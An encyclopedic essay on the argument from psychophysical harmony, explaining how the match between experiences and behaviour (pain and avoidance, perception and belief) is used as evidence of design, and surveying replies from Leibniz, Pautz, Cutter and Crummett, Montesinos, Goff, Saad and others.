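# Psychophysical harmony as evidence of design

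## What psychophysical harmony is, and the ideas needed to discuss it

Psychophysical harmony is the apparently fortunate match between conscious experiences and the bodies of the creatures that have them. For example, when a cook touches a hot pan, the burnt skin sends signals to the brain, the brain enters a certain state, the arm jerks back, and the hand hurts. Biology explains most of this well, because animals with a brain state that registers damage and pulls the limb away tend to outlive animals without one. The surprising part is that the brain state comes with pain, which feels bad and so gives the cook a reason to make the movement that the brain state causes anyway. If the same brain state had come with a pleasant warmth, or with no feeling at all, the arm might have moved in the same way, but the movement would have made no sense from the cook's point of view.

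Some philosophers argue that this match is evidence that somebody designed the laws connecting mind and body. Their argument resembles a better-known one based on the constants of physics. To judge their argument, a reader needs a few definitions, a rough outline of the theories of mind and body, and a rule for weighing evidence.

### Experiences, roles and laws

A phenomenal state, or experience, is a state there is something it is like to be in. David Chalmers's *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018) gives feeling pain and seeing a bright red square as examples. The belief that Paris is in France is not a phenomenal state, at least while the believer is thinking about something else.

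The functional role of a state consists of what causes it and what behaviour and further states it causes. In the cook's case, tissue damage causes the brain state, which makes the arm jerk, perhaps produces a shout, and leaves the cook somewhat more cautious around pans. A complete description of that role need not mention how anything feels.

The normative role of a state is what it gives its subject reason to do, believe or want. Pain gives the cook a reason to want it to stop. The visual experience of a round object gives a reason to believe that something round is there. A reason differs from a cause, since people often have good reasons to do things they never do. So the functional role of a brain state could in principle fail to match the normative role of the experience that goes with it, and harmony is the fact that the two mostly match.

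Psychophysical laws determine which experience goes with which physical state. In *Consciousness and Coincidence* (2020), Adam Pautz writes them in roughly this form: for any subject x, if x is in physical state P, then x has the experience f(P). Harmony is a feature of the function f. For many brain states, f assigns an experience that gives the subject reasons that fit the state's effects. Many other functions are conceivable. In one of Pautz's examples, f is constant and assigns every brain state the same lukewarm sensation all over the body, as if the subject were floating in a tepid pool. If experiences have no influence on bodies, cooks in that world still snatch their hands from hot pans and complain of pain, even though they feel only the lukewarm sensation.

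Pautz calls the agreement between causal roles and reasons normative harmony. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Cutter and Crummett sort its instances by the kind of experience involved, with hedonic harmony for pleasure and pain, epistemic harmony for perception, and cognitive harmony for thoughts. They put little weight on cognitive harmony because it arises only if thoughts have a felt character of their own, which many philosophers deny. They also describe a different kind of match, semantic harmony, in which people's reports and judgements about their experiences are largely true of those experiences. For example, people say that red looks more like orange than like green, and it does look that way to them. A philosopher who denied that there are any reasons would have to deny normative harmony, but could still accept that this remark about colours is true.

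Natural selection explains less of this than it seems to. It can favour creatures with some brain states over creatures with others, but it cannot change the laws that determine what each brain state feels like. Cutter and Crummett do not dispute the usual evolutionary account of why animals feel pain when injured, but they point out that it assumes the link between pain and avoidance.

### Views of mind and body

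How lucky the match looks depends a good deal on what experiences are. On dualism, experiences are distinct from physical states, and contingent laws of nature link the two, so the function f could have been different. Dualists disagree about whether experiences affect physical events. Interactionists, in the tradition of Descartes, think they do, so the hurt helps to move the cook's arm. Epiphenomenalists think experiences have no physical effects. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* entry, one brain process causes both the pain and the wince, and the pain does not cause the wince.

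Physicalism is the view that experiences are physical or functional states, or that such states wholly ground them. Physicalists of the first sort say that pain is a certain brain state, while those of the second sort say that pain is something further that the brain state necessitates. Functionalism is a view of the first sort. It identifies experiences with functional states, so being in pain is being in whatever state tracks damage and produces avoidance. This seems to give functionalists a quick answer to the puzzle of the burnt hand, because if pain is that state, nobody needs to explain why the two go together. Whether the answer works is one of the main disputes in this literature.

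Russellian monism takes its name from Bertrand Russell, who held that physics describes the structure of the world but not whatever has that structure. It describes what mass and charge do, for instance, but not what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* entry breaks the theory into three claims: physics describes only structure and change, certain underlying properties ("quiddities") fill in that structure, and those properties help make up consciousness. If the quiddities are themselves very simple experiences, the result is a form of panpsychism, on which conscious subjects exist throughout the physical world. Idealism goes further by treating experience as fundamental, so that physical facts either hold in virtue of facts about experience or do not hold at all.

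### Causal closure and two kinds of possibility

Causal closure is the principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Cutter and Crummett call it causal completeness, and they need it only for human brain events and behaviour. Applied to the cook, it means that nerves and muscles are enough to account for the arm's movement. A dualist who accepts closure must say either that the pain causes nothing physical or that it causes a movement that already has a sufficient physical cause. On both options the arm would have jerked back whatever the cook felt, so it looks like a lucky accident that the cook felt pain. Interactionists avoid this by rejecting closure, but they still have to explain why experiences move the body in sensible ways.

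Physicalists often reply that pain could not have been paired with a different brain state. "Could" has two relevant senses. A scenario is metaphysically possible if the world could really have been that way, and epistemically possible if reasoning alone cannot rule it out. For example, ancient astronomers had separate names for the Evening Star and the Morning Star. Both are the planet Venus, so it is not metaphysically possible for them to be different objects, but astronomers could not have discovered this without observing the sky. Most physicalists say something similar about pain. It may be a necessary truth that pain is a particular brain state, even though it took observation to find out which one.

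The distinction matters because the argument from harmony uses epistemic probability, meaning how strongly a reasonable person should expect something before looking. A necessary truth can have a low probability in this sense. If someone who knew only that experiences are physical states would have no idea whether pain is a state that causes avoidance or one that causes approach, that person still learns something by finding out.

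### When a fact cries out for explanation

Suppose a coin that everyone took to be fair lands heads fifteen times in a row. The probability of this with a fair coin is 1 in 32,768. People would rightly suspect a trick, because a rival hypothesis, that the coin has two heads, is not absurd and makes the run certain. The improbability alone would not justify their suspicion, since every other sequence of fifteen tosses is just as improbable. Pautz cites the philosopher Roger White for a general account along these lines, on which a fact cries out for explanation when it lowers the probability of the explanation one had favoured and raises the probability of some alternative.

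The rule for putting numbers on this is Bayes' theorem, and its most convenient form uses odds. Let T be the hypothesis that the coin is a trick one, F the hypothesis that it is fair, and E the evidence of fifteen heads. Then:

P(T|E) / P(F|E) = ( P(T) / P(F) ) × ( P(E|T) / P(E|F) )

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on a trick coin after the tosses. The right side is the prior odds, from before the tosses, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. If trick coins are so rare that the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the fifteen heads multiply those odds by 32,768, and the posterior odds are about 33 to 1 in favour of a trick coin.

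An observer who sees a jumbled sequence could also propose that someone rigged the coin to produce exactly that sequence. This hypothesis makes the evidence certain too, so the likelihood ratio is again 32,768. But there are 32,768 such hypotheses, one for each sequence, and a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 for rigging has to be spread evenly over all of them. Multiplying each one's tiny share by 32,768 only brings the odds back to about 1 to 1,000. So an argument of this kind needs a rival hypothesis that predicts the evidence much better and did not have to be tailored to fit it. Anyone who treats harmony as evidence of design has to defend both the claim that a designer would be much more likely than blind laws to produce harmony and the claim that such a designer's existence was not wildly improbable to begin with.

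### From pre-established harmony to an argument for God

The idea that mind and body agree in a way that needs explaining is more than three hundred years old. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz announced his version in 1695 and soon began to illustrate it with a pair of clocks, as Woolhouse recounts in *Pre-established Harmony Between Soul and Body*. In *The Nature and Communication of Substances*, Leibniz gives three reasons why two clocks might keep the same time. They may influence each other, as Christiaan Huygens found that two pendulums do when they hang from the same piece of wood. A craftsman may keep correcting them. Or their maker may have built them so well that they never drift apart.

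Leibniz ruled out the first explanation for soul and body because he could not conceive how anything could pass from one to the other. Descartes's followers held the second, that God moves the arm each time the soul wishes it, but Leibniz thought this reduced an ordinary event to a miracle. That left the third, with God as the maker. He considered the agreement of substances that never communicate a new proof of God's existence, "one of surprising clarity".

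Leibniz's *Principles of Nature and Grace* comes closer to the modern idea. There the soul's perceptions follow one another by laws of appetite, which concern good and evil, while bodies follow laws of motion, and the harmony holds between these two systems. But Leibniz had to explain why soul and body correspond at all, since he held that neither affects the other. Most modern dualists allow brain states to produce experiences by law, so the correlation itself is not a problem for them. They have to explain why a brain state that makes the hand pull away should produce pain instead of, say, the taste of oranges.

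Jerome Shaffer used a coincidence argument in 1964 against the view that mind and body run in parallel without interacting, and Noa Latham published a related one in 1998. The recent discussion owes more to Chalmers's 2018 article. Chalmers is known for the "hard problem" of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes give rise to experience, and the article is about why people think there is such a problem. Presumably something in the brain explains what people say about consciousness, and that explanation may never need to mention consciousness. If so, it starts to look like luck that what they say is true. Chalmers remarked that "it seems lucky that the laws are as they are", and that with other laws there might have been no experience, or pleasure in place of pain. He concluded that a good theory should tie consciousness as closely as possible to the processes that make people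 talk about it, and he drew no conclusion about a designer.

Pautz, who had raised a version of the problem in 2010, doubted Chalmers's account of where the luck comes from. Chalmers holds that it arises whenever the brain's processes could have occurred without consciousness. Pautz offers a counterexample. Suppose experiences simply are certain carbon-based brain states, and suppose evolution had produced creatures whose brains ran the same computations in silicon. On this theory, the silicon creatures would have no experiences. But the difference would be trivial, a matter of chemistry, and their own inner states would serve them just as well, so it would be odd to call humans lucky to be made of carbon.

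Pautz thinks there is a real problem only if experiences are distinct from physical states, they provide reasons by their nature, and the physical world is causally closed. Then what brain states cause and what experiences give reason to do are separate matters, and nothing explains why they agree. He calls this the normative harmony problem. He argues that declaring the psychophysical laws necessary does not solve it, because the laws still display the same unexplained pattern. He asked in passing what could explain it "short of an intelligent designer", and ended by admitting that he had no good response.

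Cutter and Crummett argue that harmony is much more probable if an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God made the universe than if naturalistic atheism is true, that is, if there is no God and the universe is not directed at anything valuable. They begin by assuming dualism and causal closure, then try to show that the argument works without either. The preprint soon drew attention outside academic philosophy, and by March 2023 the blog Naturalism Next had published a reply, *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony*. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid has since raised a related puzzle about why the psychophysical laws should apply to the states the universe happens to contain, so that there is any experience at all.

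### How it differs from older arguments from consciousness

Arguments from consciousness to God are much older than the argument from psychophysical harmony. John Locke gave one in 1689, and Robert Adams, Richard Swinburne and J. P. Moreland gave others more recently. As Cutter and Crummett reconstruct these arguments, the philosophers first reject physicalism on independent grounds. They then claim that science cannot explain why particular brain states go with particular experiences, so any explanation must appeal to an agent's intentions. They take God to be the best candidate for that agent. Swinburne adds that an explanation probably exists, because the correlations are too numerous and complicated to accept as brute facts.

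None of this depends on the correlations being fortunate, which Cutter and Crummett think is a weakness. Suppose physicists found that some particle obeys an enormously long list of unrelated laws, and that its behaviour is no more valuable than it would be under any other list. The list would be very improbable without God, but no more probable with God, since there is no reason to think God would have preferred it. The likelihood ratio would therefore be near one. Complexity favours a designer only if a designer would have some reason to want the complex arrangement.

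Ben Page (2020), in *Arguing to Theism from Consciousness*, starts from an even simpler fact, that consciousness exists, and does not try to settle whether it is material. In his opening illustration, theism and atheism start out equally probable, and consciousness has a probability of 0.75 on theism and 0.5 on atheism. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, which raises the probability of theism from 0.5 to 0.6. Page finds this version weak and hard to assess, partly because there may be many godless worlds whose laws produce consciousness easily, so he turns to a version that holds the actual laws of nature fixed. In both versions the evidence is that experience exists. That would also be true in a universe whose inhabitants felt nothing except lukewarm water, but such a universe would contain none of the evidence that Cutter and Crummett use.

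By starting from harmony, Cutter and Crummett can stay neutral on how complicated the laws are and need not refute physicalism first, but normative harmony commits them to claims about value and reasons that Swinburne's premise about complexity does not require. For example, someone who holds that pain is bad only because creatures try to avoid it can explain why the badness and the avoidance would almost have to go together in the cook's case.

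## Pain and avoidance

When the cook is burnt, the damage puts the brain into a state that Cutter and Crummett label X, and X makes the hand pull away. Biology explains both steps. A separate law pairs X with pain, so anyone in state X feels pain. The puzzle in *Psychophysical Harmony* is about this pairing and the many others like it that are involved in hedonic harmony, the pattern in which people generally avoid what feels bad and pursue what feels good.

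### Worlds with the wrong feelings

Cutter and Crummett imagine psychophysical laws that swap pleasure and pain, so that the brain state underlying pain in our world comes with pleasure, and the one underlying pleasure comes with pain. If the physical world is causally closed, the swap doesn't change anyone's behavior. People still recoil from burns, which now feel pleasant, and parents still hug their children, although hugging them hurts.

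Pautz gives an example with food. Eating rotten flesh causes a neural pattern that makes people withdraw, and eating oranges causes one that makes them eat more. Suppose the psychophysical laws swapped the two tastes, which he calls "yuck-yum inversion". People would taste rotten flesh when they bit into an orange, but they would still reach for another piece and say how good it was. Speech is also bodily movement, so their praise would have the same physical causes as ours, and no outside observer could tell the two worlds apart. Pautz admits that such people would be rationally absurd, but he doesn't think it follows that they are impossible.

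How surprising the actual pairing is depends on the alternatives. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch includes exact inversion among them, along with others such as a world where pain goes with harmless stimuli and pleasure with harmful ones. She concludes only that the probability of some different arrangement was above one half, perhaps far above, and she grants that this is much less striking than the corresponding figures for the constants of physics. A crude count supports her conclusion. If the laws could give each of two brain states pleasure, pain or a neutral feeling, there are nine possible combinations, only one of which is actual.

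The probability falls further once degrees of pain are considered. Klein's *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* (2019) draws on a catalogue of pains that the writer Grant Allen published in 1877. For almost everyone, passing a gallstone hurts more than chapped lips, and breaking a limb hurts more than pulling out a hair. In general, the worse the threat to the body, the worse the pain. There are 120 ways to rank five injuries by painfulness, and only one matches the order of the damage. But this calculation treats the five rankings as if the laws had settled each one separately. A simple law that made pain stronger as some measure of brain activity rose would put all five in the right order, so how far the probability falls depends on how simple the laws are, which nobody knows.

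### What natural selection can explain

The obvious explanation is evolutionary, and the philosopher and psychologist William James gave its classic form. He was attacking T. H. Huxley, who in 1874 had compared consciousness to the sound of a steam whistle, which the engine produces but which doesn't drive it. Klein traces the attack to James's 1879 essay "Are We Automata?", parts of which James reused in his 1890 textbook, *The Principles of Psychology*. The textbook observes that starvation, burns and suffocation are disagreeable, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. An animal that enjoyed suffocating, and so put its head under water, would live for "four or five minutes". So if feelings move bodies, natural selection will remove animals that enjoy what harms them. If feelings move nothing, James could not see why burns should not be delightful and breathing agonizing.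 He knew of exceptions, such as drunkenness, but thought they involved things that were either not vital or not universal.

Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, sets out the reasoning as follows. What is good for an animal is mostly pleasant to it, and what is bad for it is mostly unpleasant. Natural selection explains this if pleasantness and unpleasantness affect behaviour, but nothing explains it if they don't. The hypothesis that they do is therefore better. This is an inference to the best explanation, so it would lose its force if the epiphenomenalist had an equally good explanation.

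Frank Jackson suggested in 1982 that pain might be a useless accompaniment of a useful brain state. Selection often preserves useless features because they come along with useful ones. Blood, for example, is red because of the molecule that carries oxygen, and its colour need not have helped anybody survive. Klein thinks this underestimates James, who knew about by-products and had a test for them. James judged the fear of heights to be a by-product because it varies enormously from person to person and does more harm than good. Pains such as those of burns and hunger, by contrast, are much the same in everyone and track the condition of the body precisely, down to the particular discomfort of walking on a sprained ankle. Biologists take complexity and precision as signs that selection shaped a trait. For instance, they long suspected that the pecten, an intricate structure full of blood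 vessels in the eyes of birds, had some function before they had a good idea what it was. By the same standard, Klein argues, selection probably shaped these pains, and so they must have effects.

Even if he and James are right, a second difficulty remains, which Mørch traces to a 2007 article by Robinson and to Corabi's *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014). Consider two worlds in which feelings cause behavior and animals vary in what they feel when burned. In the first, the laws make pain cause avoidance and pleasure cause approach, so the animals that feel pain survive. In the second, the laws make pleasure cause avoidance and pain cause approach, so the animals that feel pleasure survive. In both worlds, the survivors avoid fire. Selection can explain why burns come with whichever feeling causes avoidance, but it cannot explain why pain is the feeling that causes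 avoidance, because it operates under laws already in place.

Klein's evidence does not close this gap. The second world would also have complex and precise feelings, with gallstones producing greater ecstasy than chapped lips. This pattern may be a good reason to think that feelings do something, as James wanted to show, but it would exist whichever feeling did it. Corabi concludes that the evolutionary argument fails. Robinson agrees with him about the laws but still considers James's challenge formidable, because an epiphenomenalist has to either explain the match or show that the rival views cannot explain it either. Cutter and Crummett, who credit both men, go further. They think the outcome of the dispute over epiphenomenalism matters little, since neither side can explain why the laws favour harmony.

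James's defender could add the missing law to the hypothesis, saying that feelings have effects and that pain in particular causes avoidance. This predicts what we find. But Mørch points out that an epiphenomenalist can be just as specific and say that pain accompanies whichever brain states cause avoidance. Each hypothesis is then about as long as the list of facts it explains, and neither explains why its law holds rather than another. Mørch's own solution is that pain makes its subject try to avoid it simply because of how it feels.

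### Mental causation without harmony

Interactionism allows pain to help move the cook's arm, but this alone does not explain harmony. Cutter and Crummett stress how many kinds of influence there could be. Pain might have pushed the arm towards the pan, or it might have shifted particles in the brain in ways that had nothing to do with avoidance. Pautz suggests that interactionists might explain harmony by saying that behaviour responds to the badness of pain, but this claims much more than that pain affects the body. To explain harmony, interactionists need laws of one special kind, as epiphenomenalists do, and the claim that minds move bodies gives no reason to expect that kind.

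Joseph Lawal, one of the contributors to the critique on Naturalism Next, doubts that anyone can conceive of the alternatives once feelings have effects. In a follow-up written with Montesinos and others, he describes a man who finds a backrub extremely painful and resolves never to have another. To his horror, his body goes on seeking them out. Lawal argues that nobody would say the pain makes the man seek backrubs. The pain causes his resolution, but something else moves his body. If every attempt to imagine pain causing pursuit turns into a case like this, then the inverted interactionist world only seems conceivable.

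Cutter and Crummett give a partial answer in their reply to Mørch. They grant that it is at least difficult to imagine pain having very different effects inside the mind, such as leaving a person with no wish to be rid of it, but they see no such difficulty about its effects on matter. The same distinction applies to the backrub case, where the man's thoughts are what one would expect and only his movements are odd. Even if Lawal is right that the man's pain does not cause the seeking, the mismatch he describes between what the man has reason to do and what his body does involves no contradiction. Showing that pain must affect the body in a sensible way, if it affects the body at all, would take a further argument.

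Matthew Adelstein, a blogger who defends the design argument, suggested another answer, that if inverted worlds must be epiphenomenalist, it is lucky that the actual world is not. Lawal replies that a person convinced that experiences have effects may not regard epiphenomenalism as a live possibility. Lawal seems to have the weaker case here. The argument from harmony needs only that reasoning alone cannot rule out epiphenomenalism, and a person can be convinced that the view is false, usually because of how the world appears to work, without being able to rule it out that way.

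### Whether pain is bad because of what it does

The puzzle so far assumes that pain is bad in itself, because of how it feels. A critic can reply that the feeling is bad only because of the role it plays in the lives of those who have it. People in the inverted world avoid the feeling that burns give them, so on this view that feeling is bad for them, and it is not a coincidence that creatures avoid what is bad for them.

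This reply fits naturally with attitudinal theories of unpleasantness, on which an experience is unpleasant because of the attitude its subject takes to it, typically a wish that it would stop. Cutter and Crummett name D. M. Armstrong, Derek Parfit and Chris Heathwood as defenders. These theories are appealing because nausea and a screeching noise do not seem to share any particular feel, but people want both to end, and that desire may be what makes both unpleasant.

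Whether the reply works depends on what the attitude is. Guy Kahane defended the view in 2009 that it is roughly felt dislike, and Murat Aydede and Eden Lin have since defended similar views. If so, the burning sensation is bad because it comes with another experience, the dislike. But felt dislike also needs a law connecting it with the body, and under some conceivable laws people who feel intense dislike would hold on to the pan. The critic has explained why burns are bad but still has to explain why felt dislike goes with avoidance, which is no easier than the original problem.

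The other version defines the attitude by behaviour. Pautz sketches it on behalf of philosophers who take experiences to be brain states. A bad sensation is, roughly, one we desire not to have, and to desire not to have it is to be disposed to withdraw from it. It is then nearly true by definition that people withdraw from bad sensations. If this account were true, it would remove the puzzle about pain. Pautz rejects it because he finds it obvious that some experiences are bad in themselves.

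Cutter and Crummett support the same judgement by imagining a person who is tortured for an hour and a mind without a body that has exactly the same experience. The mind has no limbs to pull away and no nerves to injure, so its experience has no causal ties to behaviour or physical stimuli. If the badness of the experience came from such ties, the mind's hour would not be bad, but Cutter and Crummett think it self-evident that it is. They add that somebody in severe pain might wonder, as Descartes did, whether the physical world is an illusion, but would not wonder whether the pain would then be harmless.

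Heathwood, an attitudinal theorist, takes the relevant attitude to be desire. A mind without a body can surely want its torment to stop, so he can agree that the second victim's hour is terrible. But this reply works only if wanting does not consist in dispositions to move. If wanting is a mental state that can exist in a mind with no connection to any body, then its connection with avoidance in embodied people is contingent, and the puzzle has moved again, from pain to wanting.

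A better reply may be to define wanting by its inner effects, such as seizing attention and driving the search for a way out. The bodiless victim could have a state with those effects. In the cook, a brain state has them, and natural selection can explain why that state also controls the hand. To answer this reply, Cutter and Crummett would have to change their example to a mind whose experiences cause nothing, not even the next thought. An hour of agony in such a mind still seems bad to many people. But this case is much stranger than the original, so intuitions about it deserve less weight.

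Pautz mentions a third option, fixing the standard by our own responses. Pain then counts as bad everywhere, including in minds without bodies, because people in the actual world recoil from it. This gives the right answer about the bodiless victim, but pain's badness still does not come from the nature of pain. If human nerves had worked differently, people would have been equally justified in calling the torture victim's experience good, and anyone who finds that absurd has reason to reject the proposal.

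### Trusting introspection

Most of these replies conflict with the conviction that anyone who attends to severe pain can tell it is bad, whatever it may lead to. In the 2023 critique on Naturalism Next, Sebastian Montesinos argues that the defender of harmony cannot safely rely on this conviction. If introspection is a trustworthy guide to the nature of pain, then it seems as plain from the inside that pain must go with distress and the urge to escape as that pain is bad, and the inverted world is inconceivable after all. If introspection is not trustworthy, the judgement that pain is bad everywhere loses its support, including the example of the bodiless victim. Montesinos finds a parallel in pain asymbolia, a condition in which patients report pain but seem not to mind it. He thinks a reasonable person must deny either that these patients are in pain or that pain is always bad.

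Cutter and Crummett could accept the first half of this dilemma without much loss. They already concede that the tie between pain and its mental effects is hard to break, and the urge to escape is a mental effect. Their argument requires that introspection not also reveal which way the arm will move. It is hard to see how it could, since nobody learns how nerves and muscles work by attending to a feeling.

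Montesinos has since given up on this half of his case because he has become sceptical of direct introspection, and he now relies "almost entirely" on the other half. He argues that people understand pain through an inherited everyday theory of the mind, rather than by simply observing what their pains are like. One rule of that theory is that a person who is in pain and wants it to stop will try to make it stop. The concept of pain and the judgement that pain is bad both get their meaning from the theory. In a world where people sought out pain, the everyday theory would be different and the opposite judgement would seem obvious. He concludes that we are not justified in applying our judgement to that world, or to a mind without a body.

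One can accept much of this and still doubt the conclusion. People in the inverted world would call their burns bad, but that does not show they would be right, just as a society's approval of slavery does not show that slavery is acceptable. Montesinos has a reply, since he holds that a judgement's justification depends on its place in such a theory. But this is a general doctrine about knowledge that applies far beyond pain. It would also create a problem for him, because his description of the inverted world as one where people seek out *pain* uses our concept outside the conditions that he says give it meaning. His argument is more persuasive as a reason for lower confidence. Someone who thinks that introspection has misled people about colours or the self may reasonably be less than certain that pain is intrinsically bad, and should then give hedonic harmony less weight.

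### If there are no reasons

A more drastic response is normative error theory, the view that nothing is good or bad and nobody has a reason to do or believe anything. If this view is true, there is no normative harmony to explain. Cutter and Crummett answer that the badness of excruciating pain is about as self-evident as anything in philosophy, and that denying it is too implausible, even if atheists have no other way to escape the argument.

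The critics at Naturalism Next find this too quick, because an error theorist can agree that pain is bad in the sense that people hate it and deny only that it is bad independently of anyone's attitudes. They add that about a quarter of philosophers reject objective moral facts. Presumably far fewer accept error theory about all reasons, since a person can doubt that there are moral facts and still think the cook has a reason to want the burning to stop.

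Denying that there are reasons also removes less of the puzzle than one might expect, and the critics suggest why in a footnote. The evidence can be stated neutrally, as the fact that avoidance goes with the feeling burns produce and pursuit goes with a certain other feeling. An error theorist accepts this fact, but it is still one arrangement among many, and without a designer there is no particular reason to expect it. A perfectly good God would have a reason to choose it, because if such a God exists, error theory is false and a life in which feelings and behavior match is better than one in which they don't.

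So error theory lowers the prior probability of a good God but does not change the likelihood ratio. A philosopher who is 99 per cent sure that there are no facts about value can give theism a probability of at most one per cent, because a good God requires such facts. For illustration, if the philosopher gives theism a probability of one in a thousand, and the neutral evidence is fifty times as probable with God as without, the odds move from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of just under five per cent. The philosopher remains an atheist but has good reason to be less confident.

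The same calculation applies to somebody who thinks pain is probably bad only because of its role. On that theory, God would have no reason to prefer our pairing to the inverted one, since people's lives would go equally well under both. The neutral evidence would then favour God only because the theory might be wrong. Someone certain of the theory would have no reason to change their mind about God, but few philosophers are certain of any theory of what makes pain bad.

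The argument is harder to make to non-cognitivists, who hold that calling something bad expresses an attitude rather than stating a fact. A committed non-cognitivist may be unable to suppose, even for the sake of argument, that a good God exists in the sense the argument requires. The critics suggest that one could restate the argument once more in terms of God's attitudes, with a God who dislikes it when creatures run towards agony. This version again predicts that creatures avoid pain, but it has a lower prior probability because God's tastes are chosen to fit the evidence.

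## Seeing, believing and acting

Someone who thinks that pain is bad only because people dislike it still has to explain why perception fits belief and action. When a shopper sees a ripe lemon, it seems reasonable for her to believe that a lemon is there, apparently because she sees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) uses this example to introduce the question of how an experience can justify a belief about the world. The example need not involve anything pleasant or unpleasant, so a theory of what makes pain bad does not apply to it.

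### The round ball

Cutter and Crummett illustrate epistemic harmony with a round object. Suppose a ball puts a person's brain into a state they call Y. Y makes the person shape a hand to grasp something round, say "this is round", and go through the other internal processes that accompany believing that something round is there. The psychophysical laws also give anyone in state Y an experience in which something round seems to be present. This experience justifies the same belief that the brain state produces.

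Other laws could have given people in state Y an experience of a triangle, or of random static. Given causal closure, they would still curve their hands around the ball and say "round", but the ball would look like a triangle to them. As with burns, natural selection cannot explain why this does not happen.

Pautz describes an extreme case, a world in which every brain state comes with the same lukewarm feeling all over the body. Its inhabitants are "blind as bats", yet they catch balls, sort paint samples from red through orange to yellow, and argue about which of two greens is closer to blue. Pautz uses colour to show how detailed the match between experience and report is in the actual world. The brain's colour system makes people report that some shades are more alike than others, and their colour experiences give them reason to say so. The lukewarm feeling gives the inhabitants no reason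 for such reports. At most it supports the belief that they feel lukewarm, which they rarely report.

Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, gives two reasons why a match between people's experiences and their responses would be an unlikely coincidence. First, any given experience supports only a few responses. If a treasure hunter seems to see a chest, she has reason to judge that she is seeing one and to try to open it without destroying what is inside, but no reason to apologise to her sister. Second, at any moment a person has only a few of the possible experiences and is in only a few of the states that experiences could justify. If people had nearly every experience at once, some of those experiences would fit whatever they did. Saad suggests imagining that two people picked at random swap experiences while everything else about them stays the same. If one were threading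 a needle and the other watching a football match, hardly anything either of them did would still make sense given what they saw.

This test shows how specific the match is, but not how improbable the laws are. As with the ranking of pains, one simple law might settle many cases at once. But a law can be systematic and still produce a mismatch. For example, a law might pair shapes with musical notes, with similar notes for similar shapes, so that round things came with middle C. Hearing middle C is not in itself a reason to believe that something round is nearby. A person with a normal sense of touch could learn that middle C meant round, but only because touch had already given her reasons to believe things about shape. In the lukewarm world nobody could learn even this, because the feeling never changes.

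### The beer in the fridge

So far, a belief could simply be a brain state with certain effects, but some philosophers think that conscious beliefs are also experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* entry, philosophers generally agree that there is something it is like to taste chocolate or smell coffee, but they disagree about whether there is also something it is like to think or judge. Cognitive phenomenalists hold that there is, and that conscious thoughts consist of these non-sensory experiences. *Conscious thought and the cognitive fine-tuning problem* (Goff, 2017) argues that the standard forms of this view leave something unexplained.

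On these forms of the view, what a person senses, what they think and what functional state they are in are three distinct kinds of fact. Suppose a man's functional state disposes him to walk to the fridge and take out a beer. He also consciously believes that there is beer in the fridge and consciously wants to drink some. These thoughts make sense of what he is about to do, but his functional state does not guarantee them. It could have come with the belief that the fridge is on fire and a desire to stay away from it. The cognitive fine-tuning problem is to explain why the three kinds of fact "tend to be matched in rationally appropriate ways".

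Goff's problem covers two kinds of match. Practical rationality requires that actions fit beliefs and desires, as when someone goes to the fridge because he wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Theoretical rationality requires that beliefs fit perceptions, as when someone sees a table and believes a table is there.

The match between perception and belief and the match between belief and action could each fail without the other. Suppose the man seems to see an empty fridge, concludes that it is empty, and reaches in and takes a beer. His belief fits his perception, but his action makes no sense to him. Now suppose he seems to see a fridge full of shoes, thinks "there's the beer", and takes one. His action fits his belief, but he had no evidence for the belief. The match between belief and action connects experience with the body, as with pain, while the match between perception and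 belief connects one experience with another, so it could hold or fail even in a mind without a body.

The match between belief and action is less remarkable than it looks if we consider it alone. Taking a beer is sensible for someone who wants a drink, but it is equally sensible for someone who wants to annoy his landlord and believes that opening a beer will do it. Almost any movement is rational given some peculiar combination of belief and desire, so many possible psychophysical laws would make the man's actions fit his beliefs and desires. Far fewer would also give him beliefs that fit what he has seen and heard. Most of the apparent luck is therefore in having both matches at once.

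Goff considers several solutions, including divine intervention, laws that involve value, and a basic capacity to respond to reasons. He thinks they are all wildly at odds with naturalism and concludes that cognitive phenomenalists who want to be naturalists need a better one. Cutter and Crummett find it plausible that the problem is hard to solve naturalistically if cognitive phenomenalism is true, and they treat Goff's cases as further evidence for anyone who accepts that view.

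Saad thinks Goff has aimed his challenge at the wrong target, because it does not depend on thoughts being different from sensations. On a rival view, conscious thoughts consist of sensory experiences such as inner speech. When the man thinks that there is beer in the fridge, he silently hears himself say so. But his functional state could equally have come with the silent words "the cat is on the roof", so philosophers who hold the rival view have the same thing to explain. The problem does not depend on thoughts at all, since pains and pleasures fit behaviour in the same fortunate way. Saad concludes that the problem extends far beyond Goff's "rather specific and controversial target", and he suspects that Goff knew it applied to the rival view.

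Philosophers can avoid the part of the problem about belief and action by denying that thoughts are felt in any way and treating them as functional states. Believing that there is beer in the fridge is then partly a matter of being in a state that sends a thirsty person to the fridge, so it is no surprise that people who have the belief act on it. But these philosophers still have to explain why the state that counts as believing that there is a table goes with the experience of seeing a table, which is the same puzzle as the one about the ball. So Saad is right that giving up cognitive phenomenalism does not remove the need for an explanation.

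### Reliability without experience

The puzzle about the ball assumes that the way the ball looks justifies the belief. Reliabilists deny this. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Hill's *Perceptual Experience* (2022) defends this view of perception. Y usually occurs when something round is nearby, and it makes the person believe that something round is nearby, so the belief is justified. Evolution can explain why brains have reliable processes, since an animal that mistakes cliffs for paths is likely to die early. On this view, there is no further question of why the belief that Y causes is also the justified one, because the reliability of the process that causes the belief is what justifies it.

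Pautz develops this reply for identity theorists, who say that experiences are brain states. If they are, and they justify beliefs only because of what they reliably cause, then an experience's effects and the reasons it provides are not two separate things that have to match. Pautz accepts that this might avoid the problem but rejects the view, partly because he finds it obvious that some experiences provide reasons for belief by their nature.

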